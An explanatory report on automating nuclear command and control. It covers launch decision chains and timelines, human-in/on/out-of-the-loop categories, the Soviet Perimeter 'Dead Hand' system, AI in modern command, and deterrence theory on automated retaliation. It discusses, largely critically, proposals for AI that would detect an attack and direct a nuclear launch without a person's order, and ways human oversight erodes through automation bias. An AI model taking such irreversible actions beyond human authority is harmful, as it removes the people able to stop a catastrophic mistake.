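# Removing human judgement from strategic military decisions: rationality, reliability and accountability

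## What does it mean to remove human judgement from strategic defence?

Nine states hold nuclear weapons, and each needs a way to detect an attack, decide on a response and carry it out. The people, sensors, communications and procedures for doing this are called nuclear command and control, often written NC3 when the term includes communications. Computers have been part of it from early on. In *On the Precipice*, a study of the American system for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) traces their use back to SAGE, a 1950s air-defence network in which large computers processed radar data and guided interceptions.

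Removing human judgement would mean that some part of the path to a nuclear launch, possibly the order itself, no longer depended on a person weighing the evidence, the purpose and the consequences. The replacement could be as simple as a fixed rule that sends an order when sensor readings meet set conditions, or it could be a machine-learning model, a program that has learned patterns from past data.

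A strategic decision is one that can start, widen or end a war between states, and an order to launch nuclear missiles is the clearest case. A tactical decision concerns a single engagement. The Israeli Harpy drone, for example, has been able to find, attack and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Even if a Harpy hits the wrong radar and people die, the governments involved can usually still choose what happens next, but they may not have that choice after a nuclear launch.

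The border between conventional and nuclear conflict is not always clear. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance at Pakistan, and one strike targeted an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports a claim by an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. India was attacking an airfield with conventional weapons, but an officer in Rawalpindi could not have known that from a radar track.

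### Deterrence and the pressure to be quick

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the enemy that the response would harm them more than the attack could benefit them. The enemy has to believe that the response would come even after a massive attack with little warning. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, reports that American Cold War doctrine was based on that requirement.

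A second strike is retaliation by forces that have survived an enemy's first nuclear attack. Missile submarines are the main guarantee of a second strike because they are hard for an enemy to find at sea, unlike missile silos, which stay in one place.

Decapitation is an attack meant to kill or cut off the leaders who could order retaliation. Brown and Lewis recount in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate* that, as arsenals grew, planners came to fear decapitation more than the destruction of all their weapons, since it could leave working missiles with nobody to give the order. The Americans dug bunkers and put command posts in aircraft; the Soviets did much the same and added Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for getting a launch order to the missiles that survived.

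Launch on warning means launching after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, lists what it takes: early detection, a quick presidential decision, and rapid launch by the commanders of the forces. It saves missiles that would otherwise be lost in their silos, at the risk of a mistaken launch, which is a response to an attack that is not happening. (American officials tend to call the same option "launch under attack", a label that Su and colleagues find misleading, because no warhead has gone off yet.)

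Pre-delegation gives lower-ranking people authority in advance to launch under stated conditions. Hays describes an American arrangement in which a senior officer aboard an airborne command post can direct nuclear operations under classified procedures if the command centres on the ground stop working. In a related practice, British prime ministers write "letters of last resort" instructing the captains of missile submarines what to do if all communications fail.

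Pre-delegation already takes the decision away from the head of government, but gives it to another person, who can assess the situation at the time. The British letters are closer to a program, because the prime minister has to decide in advance how to respond to a war that has not happened. A captain still has to read the letter and act on it.

### The decision chain

Command systems differ from state to state, and most are secret. Outside analysts have described the American one in some detail. It has six stages: detection, assessment, advice to the leader, decision, authentication of the order, and execution. Machines could do work at every stage, but automating some stages would remove much more human judgement than automating others.

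The first step is detection, in which satellites pick up the heat of a rocket's exhaust and ground radars later pick up the missile itself. Most of this has long been automated. Hays notes that by the 1970s American warning satellites used automated recognition to tell a missile plume from its background. Engineers still have to judge what counts as a signal, but they do so years beforehand, when they set the thresholds.

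Warning teams then assess whether the report is true. Detection and this assessment together make up early warning. The teams work at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, and at Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the American nuclear forces. They declare no, medium or high confidence that the threat is real. Software that merges data from many sensors could produce that rating, and it might rule out false alarms from space debris and solar reflections better than people do.

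A system without human judgement could lack a sense of context. The Congressional Research Service records an argument that a president and advisers would be unlikely, in today's conditions, to read ambiguous warning as an all-out attack from Russia. That inference depends on political knowledge that an infrared image does not provide. Designers could also give a model diplomatic reporting, but they would have to decide how much weight it should have relative to sensor data, and Su and colleagues point out that there have been very few nuclear crises to train on.

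Next, the commander of STRATCOM briefs the president on the threat, the options and their consequences, mainly civilian casualties in Russia, and recommends a course of action. Other senior officials are on the call if they can join in time. According to Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, they only listen unless the president asks for their views.

Software could draft the options. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms-control director on the US National Security Council, suggests in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that an AI system might advise dropping targets that matter little to the president's political objective, or that other weapons have already destroyed. Choosing which targets to drop is partly a judgement about the purpose of the war, and a human adviser who makes that judgement can expect the president to ask for the reasons behind it.

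In the United States, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. The president can pick a prepared war plan, ask for a different one if time allows, or wait. If a rule or a model made that choice instead, nobody would consider at the time whether the warning was credible, or what retaliation would achieve once deterrence had failed.

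The president authenticates the order by reading out codes from a card nicknamed the "biscuit". According to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, the check takes a few seconds and sending the order takes a couple of minutes. A machine may well do the mechanical work of matching codes more reliably than a person. But the officers who handle the order also have a duty to follow it only if it is legal. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. A system that only compared codes would remove that consultation.

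The crews of the missiles, submarines and bombers carry out the order. They authenticate it again, and the procedures require two people to act together to launch. Connecting the order directly to the missiles would save a minute or two, but it would remove the last people who might notice a mistake before launch, and nobody can recall a missile once it has left its silo. Blair writes that he knows of one such mistake, made during an exercise, when STRATCOM retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

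### How many minutes are left

A land-based missile takes about thirty minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. The Congressional Research Service estimates that one fired from a submarine near the American coast might take half that. Blair, a former launch officer, reconstructed how the American chain of command would use the thirty minutes, though his timeline has no official standing.

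| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the missile's exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams report their first level of confidence |
| 4 to 9 | The president and any advisers within reach join a conference |
| 9 to 10 | The commander of STRATCOM briefs the president |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates; ground radars confirm the attack between minutes 10 and 15 |
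| 17 to 17.5 | The president names an option and authenticates |
| 18 to 20 | The Pentagon war room sends the order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews check the order and unlock their weapons |
| 22 to 27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads detonate |

That leaves the president about seven minutes, the first of which pass before the radars have confirmed anything. Other estimates vary. Brown and Lewis cite a 2012 commission of the disarmament group Global Zero, which gave a figure of at most twelve minutes. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts put it below ten, and Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, arrives at two or three minutes at best. The estimates all start from the same flight time but differ because they allow different amounts of time for checking the warning and launching the missiles.

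A submarine attack leaves even less time. Blair allows ten minutes before the president begins to deliberate, and another ten from the president's choice to the last silo launch. These steps take twenty minutes in total, but the submarine's missiles would arrive in fifteen. Launch on warning could then work only if the Americans rushed or skipped steps, or if the enemy had aimed the missiles at something other than the silos.

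Better software could recover some of this time. Hays argues that AI, if designed and operated well, could make the warning data clearer and so allow a longer conference with more people. Automating the early stages would then add human judgement to the later ones. But the time it can save is limited, because the main guard against a false alarm is agreement between two independent kinds of sensor. Software cannot provide that agreement before the ground radars detect the missiles, which on Blair's timeline does not happen until mid-flight.

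The deadline is also partly a matter of policy. Most American nuclear weapons are on submarines at sea, out of reach of such an attack, and *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* concludes that deterrence no longer needs a quick launch from the silos. Brown and Lewis would have the president order the military to plan for retaliation over days. Defenders of the prompt option reply, in the Congressional Research Service's summary, that having both prompt and delayed options gives a president flexibility, which strengthens deterrence. Waiting is also dangerous, since any nuclear detonation on American territory would be catastrophic, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* acknowledges. Still, a state that is prepared to wait gives its decision-makers far more than seven minutes to think, unless it expects the first detonations to kill them.

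### In, on and out of the loop

Specialists classify automated weapons by a person's role in the machine's cycle of sensing and acting, called the loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person authorises the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself, but a person watching can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts without a person's authorisation, and nobody can stop it in time. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* takes its wording for the first category from a 2012 Pentagon definition about operators selecting and authorising specific targets, so the vocabulary that governments now use for nuclear weapons was originally used for battlefield weapons.

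A human is on the loop only if they can intervene in time. Suppose a ship's defensive gun fires at an incoming missile twenty seconds after detecting it, unless the operator presses a stop button. An operator who needs ten seconds to make sense of the screen is on the loop. If the enemy then introduces a faster missile and the gun has to fire after five seconds, the operator is out of the loop, even though the button still works and the manual still describes a supervised weapon.

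Existing rules allow for weapons of this type. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. It waives that review for operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vessels or vehicles by intercepting "time-critical or saturation attacks". People may be too slow to stop such attacks themselves, but this means they may also be too slow to supervise the weapon.

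A change of policy can also move a system between categories. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone that its maker Anduril has marketed as having an operator on the loop. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said the operator must still make the final decision on each target, which puts the human in the loop. The drone could operate without that approval if its users allowed it.

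The same applies to a nuclear system that would launch on warning unless the president vetoed it. In an attack by land-based missiles, the president would have some minutes to use the veto and so would be on the loop. If the missiles came from a nearby submarine, the time might run out during the briefing, leaving the president out of the loop.

### Three ways of losing human judgement

Terms such as "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" describe who can authorise or stop an action, but not whether that person is able to judge it, which matters just as much for strategic decisions.

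A government removes human judgement most plainly when it formally gives a machine the authority to launch once certain conditions hold. Delegation can also be partial. In the ChinaTalk discussion, Vaddi imagines a president who approves one overall option, after which autonomous weapons already in the region strike their targets without separate approval for each. He adds that no American nuclear delivery system has such autonomy now. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms, insists in the same discussion that a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons. After that, he expects people to delegate a good deal, perhaps to AI.

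A person can also stay in the decision chain but only confirm what the machine recommends. Suppose the machine recommends a launch, and the president, with two minutes to decide and no other source of information, approves it. The president is formally in the loop, but whether they contribute anything depends on whether they were ever likely to refuse. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes refusal less likely.

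Human judgement can be lost even earlier, when a machine shapes what the person sees. The president may have the full seven minutes and complete freedom to refuse, yet learn of the attack through a software-generated confidence rating and choose from options that software drafted. The president would not notice if the software had left an option out. Su and colleagues add that users often cannot tell how such a model reached its conclusion, and that corrupted training data could skew its output.

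McGuire calls a ban on AI anywhere in NC3 "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to bring large benefits for early warning, and would reserve only the decision to use the weapons for the president. If the software is accurate, the president is better informed and still makes that decision. But his distinction between informing and deciding, which national pledges of human control also leave vague, is hard to maintain under time pressure. With three minutes to act, a president who is told "high confidence" and given a single recommended response has very little left to decide.

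A government needs different safeguards depending on which of these losses it is trying to prevent. A ban on automatic launch rules out formal delegation but not the other two. Someone who merely confirms a system's recommendation needs more time and the authority to refuse. These would help little if a president's whole picture of the attack comes from one system. That president needs evidence that did not come through that system.

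## Has any country automated the decision to launch nuclear weapons?

No state is confirmed to have deployed a system that could launch nuclear weapons without a person giving the order. The Soviet Union came closest with Perimeter, known in the West as the Dead Hand. Perimeter automated most of the steps before and after the order, and Soviet engineers designed a version that would have automated the order itself. Most of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from a few retired officers and designers, who disagree about whether the fully automated version ever entered service.

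### Why the Soviet Union built Perimeter

David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the late arms race, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to fear a decapitation strike in the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to station Pershing II missiles in Europe. Vitalii Kataev, who had worked in the Communist Party's defence department, gave a similar view in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a collection of interviews with Cold War planners. He concluded that the Pershings' only possible target was the leadership in Moscow, because they could not reach most Soviet missiles.

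Soviet plans for nuclear retaliation required the surviving launch crews to receive an order, but an attack might kill everyone entitled to give one. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a government commission of the late 1960s that recommended riding out an attack and then retaliating with whatever weapons were left. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 percent of the mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

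Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist who worked on Perimeter, told Hines and colleagues that well-informed Soviet leaders did not trust their missiles or communications to survive an attack, and so preferred to strike first. Surikov and Podvig disagree about Soviet strategy, but communications were a weak point in both accounts.

The Soviet leadership turned to automation rather than give generals authority to launch if Moscow fell, as the Americans had done with their own generals. Blair (2014) writes that such pre-delegation was "anathema" in a political culture of centralised control. According to West Hawaii Today (2012), Colonel Valery Yarynich was assigned to perfect the troubled, "partially automatic" system, known as Perimeter. He later became one of the main sources on it. Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985.

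### From activation to launch

In peacetime, Soviet forces physically could not carry out a launch order. The leaders first had to send what Podvig calls a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order. He thinks the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff probably all had to take part in the call. Since this command did not launch anything, they could send it in response to a warning they did not fully trust, then wait to see whether nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet territory.

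The preliminary command could also authorise a reserve command post to act if the leaders died. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, gives three conditions for this:

- The supreme commander has given permission in advance, probably at the same time as the preliminary command.
- The equipment confirms that there is no contact with the supreme commander.
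- Sensors that record seismic signals and other effects of nuclear explosions detect them inside the country.

If all three conditions held, the post could launch with its own codes. The system may also have had a timer. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* quotes a *Wired* account in which the system shut down if its link to the General Staff still worked and between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack.

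Requiring these conditions together protects against a single fault. An earthquake might trip a seismic sensor and a broken cable might cut off Moscow, but both would have to happen during a crisis, after the leaders had switched the system on. In a war, the conditions are no longer independent. Conventional bombing could break the lines to Moscow, and one stray warhead could produce a real explosion for the sensors to detect. Podvig notes that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate against a single detonation, assuming it was an accident. The crew of a reserve post that had lost contact with them would not know of that decision.

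Once the post gave the order, it would fire command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. They would broadcast the launch order and codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes as they flew. Missiles in silos could then launch without their crews doing anything.

The Soviets tested this relay on 13 November 1984. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reconstructed the exercise from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. The General Staff, working from a simulated war room in Leningrad, activated a radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket took off and passed the order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, which were 40 minutes apart, and at the time they looked like an unremarkable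 test.

The exercise showed that an order could reach a missile and fire it without a local crew, but not whether a person or a machine would have given the order at the radio station in a real war.

### The version that planners rejected

Under the original plan, the leaders would have activated Perimeter at the first signs of an attack. If the system received no order to stop within a set period, it would have launched the command rockets by itself. According to the 2001 chapter, this was meant to guarantee retaliation if the leaders died, while letting them cancel if the warning turned out to be false.

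In 1993, Surikov told Hines and colleagues that he and his subordinates had designed the trigger, which used seismic, light and radiation sensors to fire the command rockets if the leaders were dead or could not communicate. The director of his institute and the party secretary responsible for military industry approved the concept. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, and the trigger "was never realized".

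According to the 2001 chapter, the reason was a fear that nobody could stop the algorithm once it was running. For example, a General Secretary could learn that an alarm was false but be unable to cancel because the line to the command post had failed. Under the automatic plan, that failure would have led to a launch, whereas in the system the Soviets are thought to have deployed, it only allows the people in the post to launch.

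Podvig also describes a later idea, discussed in Soviet documents from the 1980s, of switching on an automatic mode during a "threatening period" and telling the adversary about it, presumably to discourage a decapitating strike. The documents show that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the system never operated in this way.

### Where the accounts conflict

Blair made Perimeter public in October 1993. According to a New York Times report carried by The Roanoke Times (1993), some American intelligence analysts thought it possible but unlikely that such a system existed. Later testimony has largely confirmed that it did, but how much the people inside the system could decide remains unclear.

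In Blair's version, the small team at the radio station carries out "certain mechanical procedures" and everything else is automatic. Hoffman gives people a much larger role in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, which summarizes part of his book. He writes that the Soviets had second thoughts about full automation and left the decision to three duty officers in a bunker deep underground. In the *Wired* account, which drew on interviews with Yarynich, a person in the bunker also decides whether to press the button. That person might be a senior minister or a 25-year-old junior officer.

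General Korobushin contradicts both Surikov and Hoffman. Surikov credits him with getting the automatic trigger rejected, but Korobushin told Hines and colleagues in 1992 that a system was in place that would launch all the remaining missiles automatically, with "no need for anyone to push a button". When they asked whether an earthquake could set it off, he said that it was switched off and would be activated only in a crisis.

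| Account | Who or what gives the launch order |
|---|---|
| Blair, 1993 | Automatic apparatus, with a small team for mechanical steps |
| Korobushin, 1992 interview | The system itself, once activated in a crisis |
| Surikov, 1993 interview | No automatic trigger, because the General Staff rejected it |
| Hoffman | Three surviving duty officers |
| Yarynich, through *Wired* | Whoever is on duty in the bunker |
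| Podvig, 2025 | Someone in the chain of command; the crew's autonomy is unknown |

The semi-automatic version is more likely. Surikov had designed the trigger and had little reason to make up the claim that it was rejected, and the documents Podvig cites support his account. Korobushin made his remark while answering a question about American nuclear strategy, to show that an attack on Soviet command posts would have been futile. The interviewers worked from notes, so he may have been describing the automatic relay more than the decision. It would still be rash to dismiss him entirely, because he had been deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces.

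The evidence is also weaker than the number of accounts makes it look, because much of the literature goes back to the same few people. The notes to the 2001 chapter list Blair and Yarynich among its main sources, and Podvig's 2025 paper relies on a book by Yarynich for several of the procedures.

Sources also disagree about who could switch the system on. Blair says the General Staff could, and claims that the military held all the codes needed for an all-out strike. Podvig insists that the preliminary command required the national leadership's authority. The Institute for Security and Technology (2019) likewise says that Russia's highest political and military leaders control the use of its nuclear weapons. This matters because activation was the last point at which anyone outside the bunker would weigh the political situation.

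Even on Hoffman's account, the three officers might have had little evidence on which to base a decision. They would have known that the lines to Moscow were dead and that the sensors had detected explosions, and both facts would have come from the system they were meant to check. They could have refused to launch, but it is hard to say what evidence would have led them to refuse.

Perimeter probably still exists in some form. Hoffman writes that it does, and in 2011 Sergei Karakaev, commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that it was on combat duty. Its present configuration is secret. Podvig infers that the basic procedures have stayed the same since Soviet times, because the conditions that shaped them have not changed, but he allows that some details may differ.

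### How the United States dealt with the same problem

American planners had the same fear. Discussing documents that the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained, Blair writes that a series of secret studies all concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the political and military leadership and destroy its means of sending orders.

The main American answer was to keep some commanders alive and let them decide. From 1961 to 1990 the Air Force always had a command aircraft in the air, codenamed Looking Glass, with a general or admiral on board. Soviet officers noticed these aircraft. Korobushin believed that they carried a recording of the president's voice to activate launch commands, and said that in 1977 the Soviets developed "a similar but better system". (His description may be muddled. The United States did have rockets that could broadcast a recorded launch order, but people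 had to decide to send it.)

An aircraft helps only if someone aboard has the authority to act. Successive presidents gave generals and admirals, some of middle rank, conditional authority to launch. Blair dates these arrangements from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s, and in 1993 he presumed they were still in force. The conditions, which were close to Perimeter's, were a loss of contact with the national leadership and signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He called this America's "own version of the doomsday machine", with less technology and more people who could launch.

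The comparison holds for the conditions, but the two systems would fail in different ways. An American general with pre-delegated authority could talk to any surviving commanders and decide to wait, but could also panic or exceed the instructions. The Soviet leaders worried more about disloyal or reckless officers, so they withheld launch authority until the equipment had confirmed that the conditions were met. Podvig reports that Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

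Missile submarines reduce the pressure on both kinds of system, because they can wait while a successor to the president emerges and assesses the situation. But their crews still need a lawful order, which they cannot give themselves. The United States uses aircraft to relay orders to the submarines, while Britain keeps instructions on board in letters of last resort. Blair reported that Russia was still building deep command posts in the Urals, with hardened antennas for reaching submerged submarines.

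Neither superpower is known to have removed the person who gives the launch order. The Soviet Union went further than the United States in automating the steps after the order, since its silo missiles could fire without their crews. Soviet leaders also had a strong motive to automate the order itself, and senior officials had approved a design, but the leaders turned it down. This suggests that automation can look worse to the people responsible for it than it does in theory. But this was one decision about one simple algorithm, which the General Staff rejected because it might be impossible to stop. A government might decide differently if it trusted its software more or its officers less.

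### AI in nuclear command in 2025 and 2026

Perimeter was automated but did not need artificial intelligence in today's sense. Sensors, a timer and a fixed rule would have been enough. Evidence that a state has automated part of its command system therefore does not show that it uses machine learning there, although public debate often confuses automation with machine learning.

The United States discloses the most. Its satellites have long detected launches automatically, but newer uses of automation are at an earlier stage. Larsen (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, describes the old American command system as undergoing a major change, and plans for its replacement now include AI. General Anthony Cotton, then the head of STRATCOM, said in October 2024 that the command was exploring AI for this modernisation, but he ruled out letting it make the decisions. Former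 officials on ChinaTalk also treated better early warning and AI advice on targets mainly as future possibilities. Vaddi stated more definitely that no American nuclear delivery system can yet choose its own targets, but that statement covers only the weapons, not the software that informs a president.

The claim that AI now runs or improves Russia's Perimeter system is an inference. Reports of upgrades, like the one in IEEE Spectrum's headline, do not establish it, because an upgrade could mean new rockets or better radios. Changes in Russian doctrine give a somewhat better reason to expect AI in early warning. Podvig points out that the 2020 doctrine allows Russia to use nuclear weapons if it receives reliable data about a ballistic missile launch, and that Russia widened this in 2024 to cover a massive launch of air and space weapons. A state that might act on sensor data alone would want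 software that analyzes the data quickly. But Podvig warns that the wording may serve mainly to keep an attacker uncertain, and he does not conclude that Russia prefers to launch on warning.

The evidence on China is just as indirect. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a move towards an "early warning counterstrike" posture, a form of launch on warning that depends on new satellites and radars. China is also investing heavily in military AI. It is reasonable to suspect that China will use AI to process warning data, and it may already do so. But neither fact shows which AI systems, if any, are part of Chinese nuclear command, or how developed they are.

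There is no good public evidence that any of the three has given AI authority to launch. That is only mildly reassuring, because Perimeter had been on duty for eight years before Blair described it in a newspaper. Some American intelligence analysts still doubted that it existed, even though they had been able to watch its rockets fly in 1984. New software in a command bunker would be harder to detect, because installing it involves no launch that anyone could track.

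## Why might a government want a machine to decide?

The Soviet officials who approved an automatic trigger, which the General Staff later rejected, were trying to make their threat to retaliate believable. The enemy had reason to doubt it, because the Soviet leaders might die before they could respond, or survive and see no point in responding. An automatic launch system seems to address both problems. Its supporters argue that it would commit a government to a response that a person might not carry out, and that it would respond faster than a person could.

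### Retaliation after deterrence has failed

Suppose a government threatens to retaliate in order to deter an attack, but an enemy destroys most of the country's cities anyway. Launching the surviving missiles would not bring anyone back. Kavka (1978) grants in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* that retaliating would punish the leaders responsible and stop them from dominating the post-war world. But it would also kill many millions of innocent people and set back the world's recovery, and the extra fallout might even destroy the human race. A leader in that position could reasonably decide not to launch.

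The enemy can work this out beforehand and conclude that the threat is empty. Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* describes an influential response from the 1950s. Its supporters accepted that fighting a full-scale nuclear war would be suicidal, and so irrational, but argued that seriously threatening one could still be rational. They then needed a way to make the enemy believe the threat.

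The economist Thomas Schelling suggested that a state could gain by giving up some of its options. In the game of chicken, for example, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so an opponent who sees this has to swerve to avoid a crash.

Schelling also described a milder method, which he illustrated with two mountain climbers tied together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, which makes an accident more likely, and the other may give in to avoid a fall. A state can similarly raise the risk of an accident by putting its missiles on high alert or letting junior officers launch them.

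Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) apply this reasoning to AI in *Out of the Loop*. They point out that, barring an accident, someone still has to choose to launch under each of those arrangements, and the enemy may doubt that anyone would. An automated system could remove most of that doubt, because the consequences of nuclear war affect a program's decision only if its designers include them. People would still have to design the system and switch it on, and perhaps refrain from overriding it.

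In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the strategist Herman Kahn described an extreme version of the idea, a "doomsday machine". A computer connected to enough bombs to wipe out humanity would set them off if it detected a nuclear attack on its owner. The threat would be terrifying and nearly certain to be carried out. Kahn still rejected the machine, because a single failure would kill everyone and nobody could control it. The systems discussed today would fire an ordinary arsenal, but a milder form of his objection still applies, because making a launch impossible to call off makes the threat more convincing but also more dangerous.

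### Can a leader simply resolve to retaliate?

A government might hope to manage without a machine by firmly making up its mind, but philosophers have disagreed about whether a rational leader could do this.

Kavka imagined a nation with a rival that will probably attack unless the nation really intends to retaliate. Bluffing would be risky because the rival could discover it through leaks or espionage. Intending to retaliate would very likely prevent the attack, but if the attack came anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

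Kavka concluded that it could be right to form the intention to retaliate even though it would be wrong to act on it. The intention affects what the enemy does, and if it deters an attack, the occasion for retaliating never comes. The conclusion sounds absurd because people normally judge an intention by the act it aims at. Someone who plans a murder, and fails only because the victim has a heart attack first, seems about as bad as a murderer.

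A rational and moral leader may be unable to form the intention to launch. If they know that they will have conclusive reasons not to launch, they cannot sincerely plan to do so. They can promise themselves that they will, but Kavka counts this only as trying to intend it. He calls such a person "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". A leader with selfish reasons not to launch, such as a hope that the enemy would spare the remaining towns, would face the same problem.

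David Gauthier disagreed in a 1984 article, *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality*. As Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, summarises his position, if it is rational to make the threat, carrying it out needs no separate justification. Some invented numbers help to show what is at stake. Suppose that being attacked costs a country 100, and that retaliating raises the cost to 120 because the enemy fires again. If the country does not intend to retaliate, it has a 50 percent chance of being attacked, so its expected loss is 50. If it does intend to, the chance falls to 5 percent and the expected loss is only 6. Intending to retaliate is clearly the better policy, even though following it after an attack turns a loss of 100 into one of 120. For Gauthier, the leader who follows it then is still acting rationally. (The sum leaves out mistaken launches, which would count against the policy.)

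The philosopher David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains*, admired Gauthier's paper but took Kavka's side. He thought intending to retaliate and retaliating had to be judged separately. Gauthier later revised his view in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). On MacIntosh's reading, the 1984 theory was meant to show that both threats and promises to cooperate could be rational, while the later version defended only the promises. MacIntosh thinks neither version succeeds, and that rational leaders would have to change their aims until they cared about carrying out the threat.

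A political leader cannot easily do that, and an enemy would find it hard to tell whether they had. Brams and Kilgour concluded that Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if the state has bound itself in advance, so that it is certain to carry out the threat. Otherwise, they warned, the threat is empty and invites an attack.

A machine would bind a state in this way by moving the decision to before an attack. Leaders would choose whether to switch the system on while the threat could still prevent an attack. After an attack, when retaliation may be pointless, nobody would have to decide whether to retaliate. A leader could therefore switch the system on without planning to do something they would later have conclusive reasons not to do.

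This is the best argument for automation, but it does not make the retaliation less harmful. If the system launched, the leader who switched it on would still have caused the deaths. Kavka notes that some moral views would forbid deliberately risking such an act, however unlikely it was. Automation also removes the leader's choice about whether to retaliate, which they would need if the attack turned out to be an accident.

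### How much does certainty add?

Suppose that an attack is worth 10 to the attacker and that retaliation would cost it 100. If p is the chance of retaliation, the attacker can expect to gain 10 − 100p. That is positive only if p is below 10 percent. (If retaliation also wiped out the gain of 10, the threshold would be about 9 percent, which makes little difference.)

The attacker cannot know p, so what matters is its belief. Here are three possible beliefs:

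| What the attacker believes | Chance of retaliation | Expected result of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| The leaders will probably be dead or unwilling to retaliate | 5% | +5 |
| Submarines will survive, but someone must decide to use them | 50% | −40 |
| A machine will retaliate automatically | 95% | −85 |

If the chance of retaliation is 5 percent, the attacker expects to gain by attacking. An automatic system would prevent the attack, but so would submarines, even if the attacker thought there was only an even chance that anyone would order them to fire. Automation would increase the attacker's expected loss, but it would add nothing to deterrence in this example, because the attacker already has enough reason not to attack once the chance of retaliation is above the threshold.

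A supporter of automation could reply that an attacker may have more to gain. With a gain of 60, it would attack at a 50 percent chance of retaliation but not at 95 percent. Its leaders might see that much to gain in a crisis if they expected to be attacked themselves and thought waiting would be nearly as bad for them as a war. But the loss from nuclear retaliation might be far more than ten times what an attack could gain. If the loss were 1,000 and the gain still 10, a chance of just over 1 percent would be enough to deter the attack.

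An enemy may doubt that its victim will retaliate because it thinks the victim will have no weapons left, nobody will be able to send the order, or the leaders will choose not to. Submarines mainly help with the first problem and protected command posts with the second. Automation is most distinctive as a way to deal with the third.

That makes it most relevant to threats that people already doubt for this reason. The French president Charles de Gaulle questioned whether the United States would "trade New York for Paris", meaning whether it would fight a nuclear war for an ally and lose its own cities. Few people would be as sceptical about American retaliation for an attack on New York.

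### Speed and decapitation

Even a leader who is prepared to retaliate may not have time. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that new weapons were making this problem, which they called "attack-time compression", much worse. They were worried about stealthy cruise missiles, which are hard to see on radar, and hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. They quoted an engineer at the research organisation RAND who said that a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch.

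Under one proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to different attacks. An AI system would then detect an attack, choose the most suitable of the approved responses, and direct the forces to carry it out. Unlike Perimeter, it would base the response on its own assessment of the incoming attack.

Lowther and McGiffin also listed three alternatives. The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, for example by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could put missiles close to its rivals, giving them the same time pressure and a reason to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin said that the choice of option was not their main concern. They also admitted that AI had failed many times, and that a system could not learn nuclear war through repeated play, as a program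 can learn the board game Go.

Their critics concentrated on the AI option. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) described it as giving AI control of the launch button. *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Lowther, 2019) complained that this was a straw man, since AI was only one of four possibilities. But the original article did propose a system that "detects, decides, and directs", so it was reasonable to read it as proposing automatic launch.

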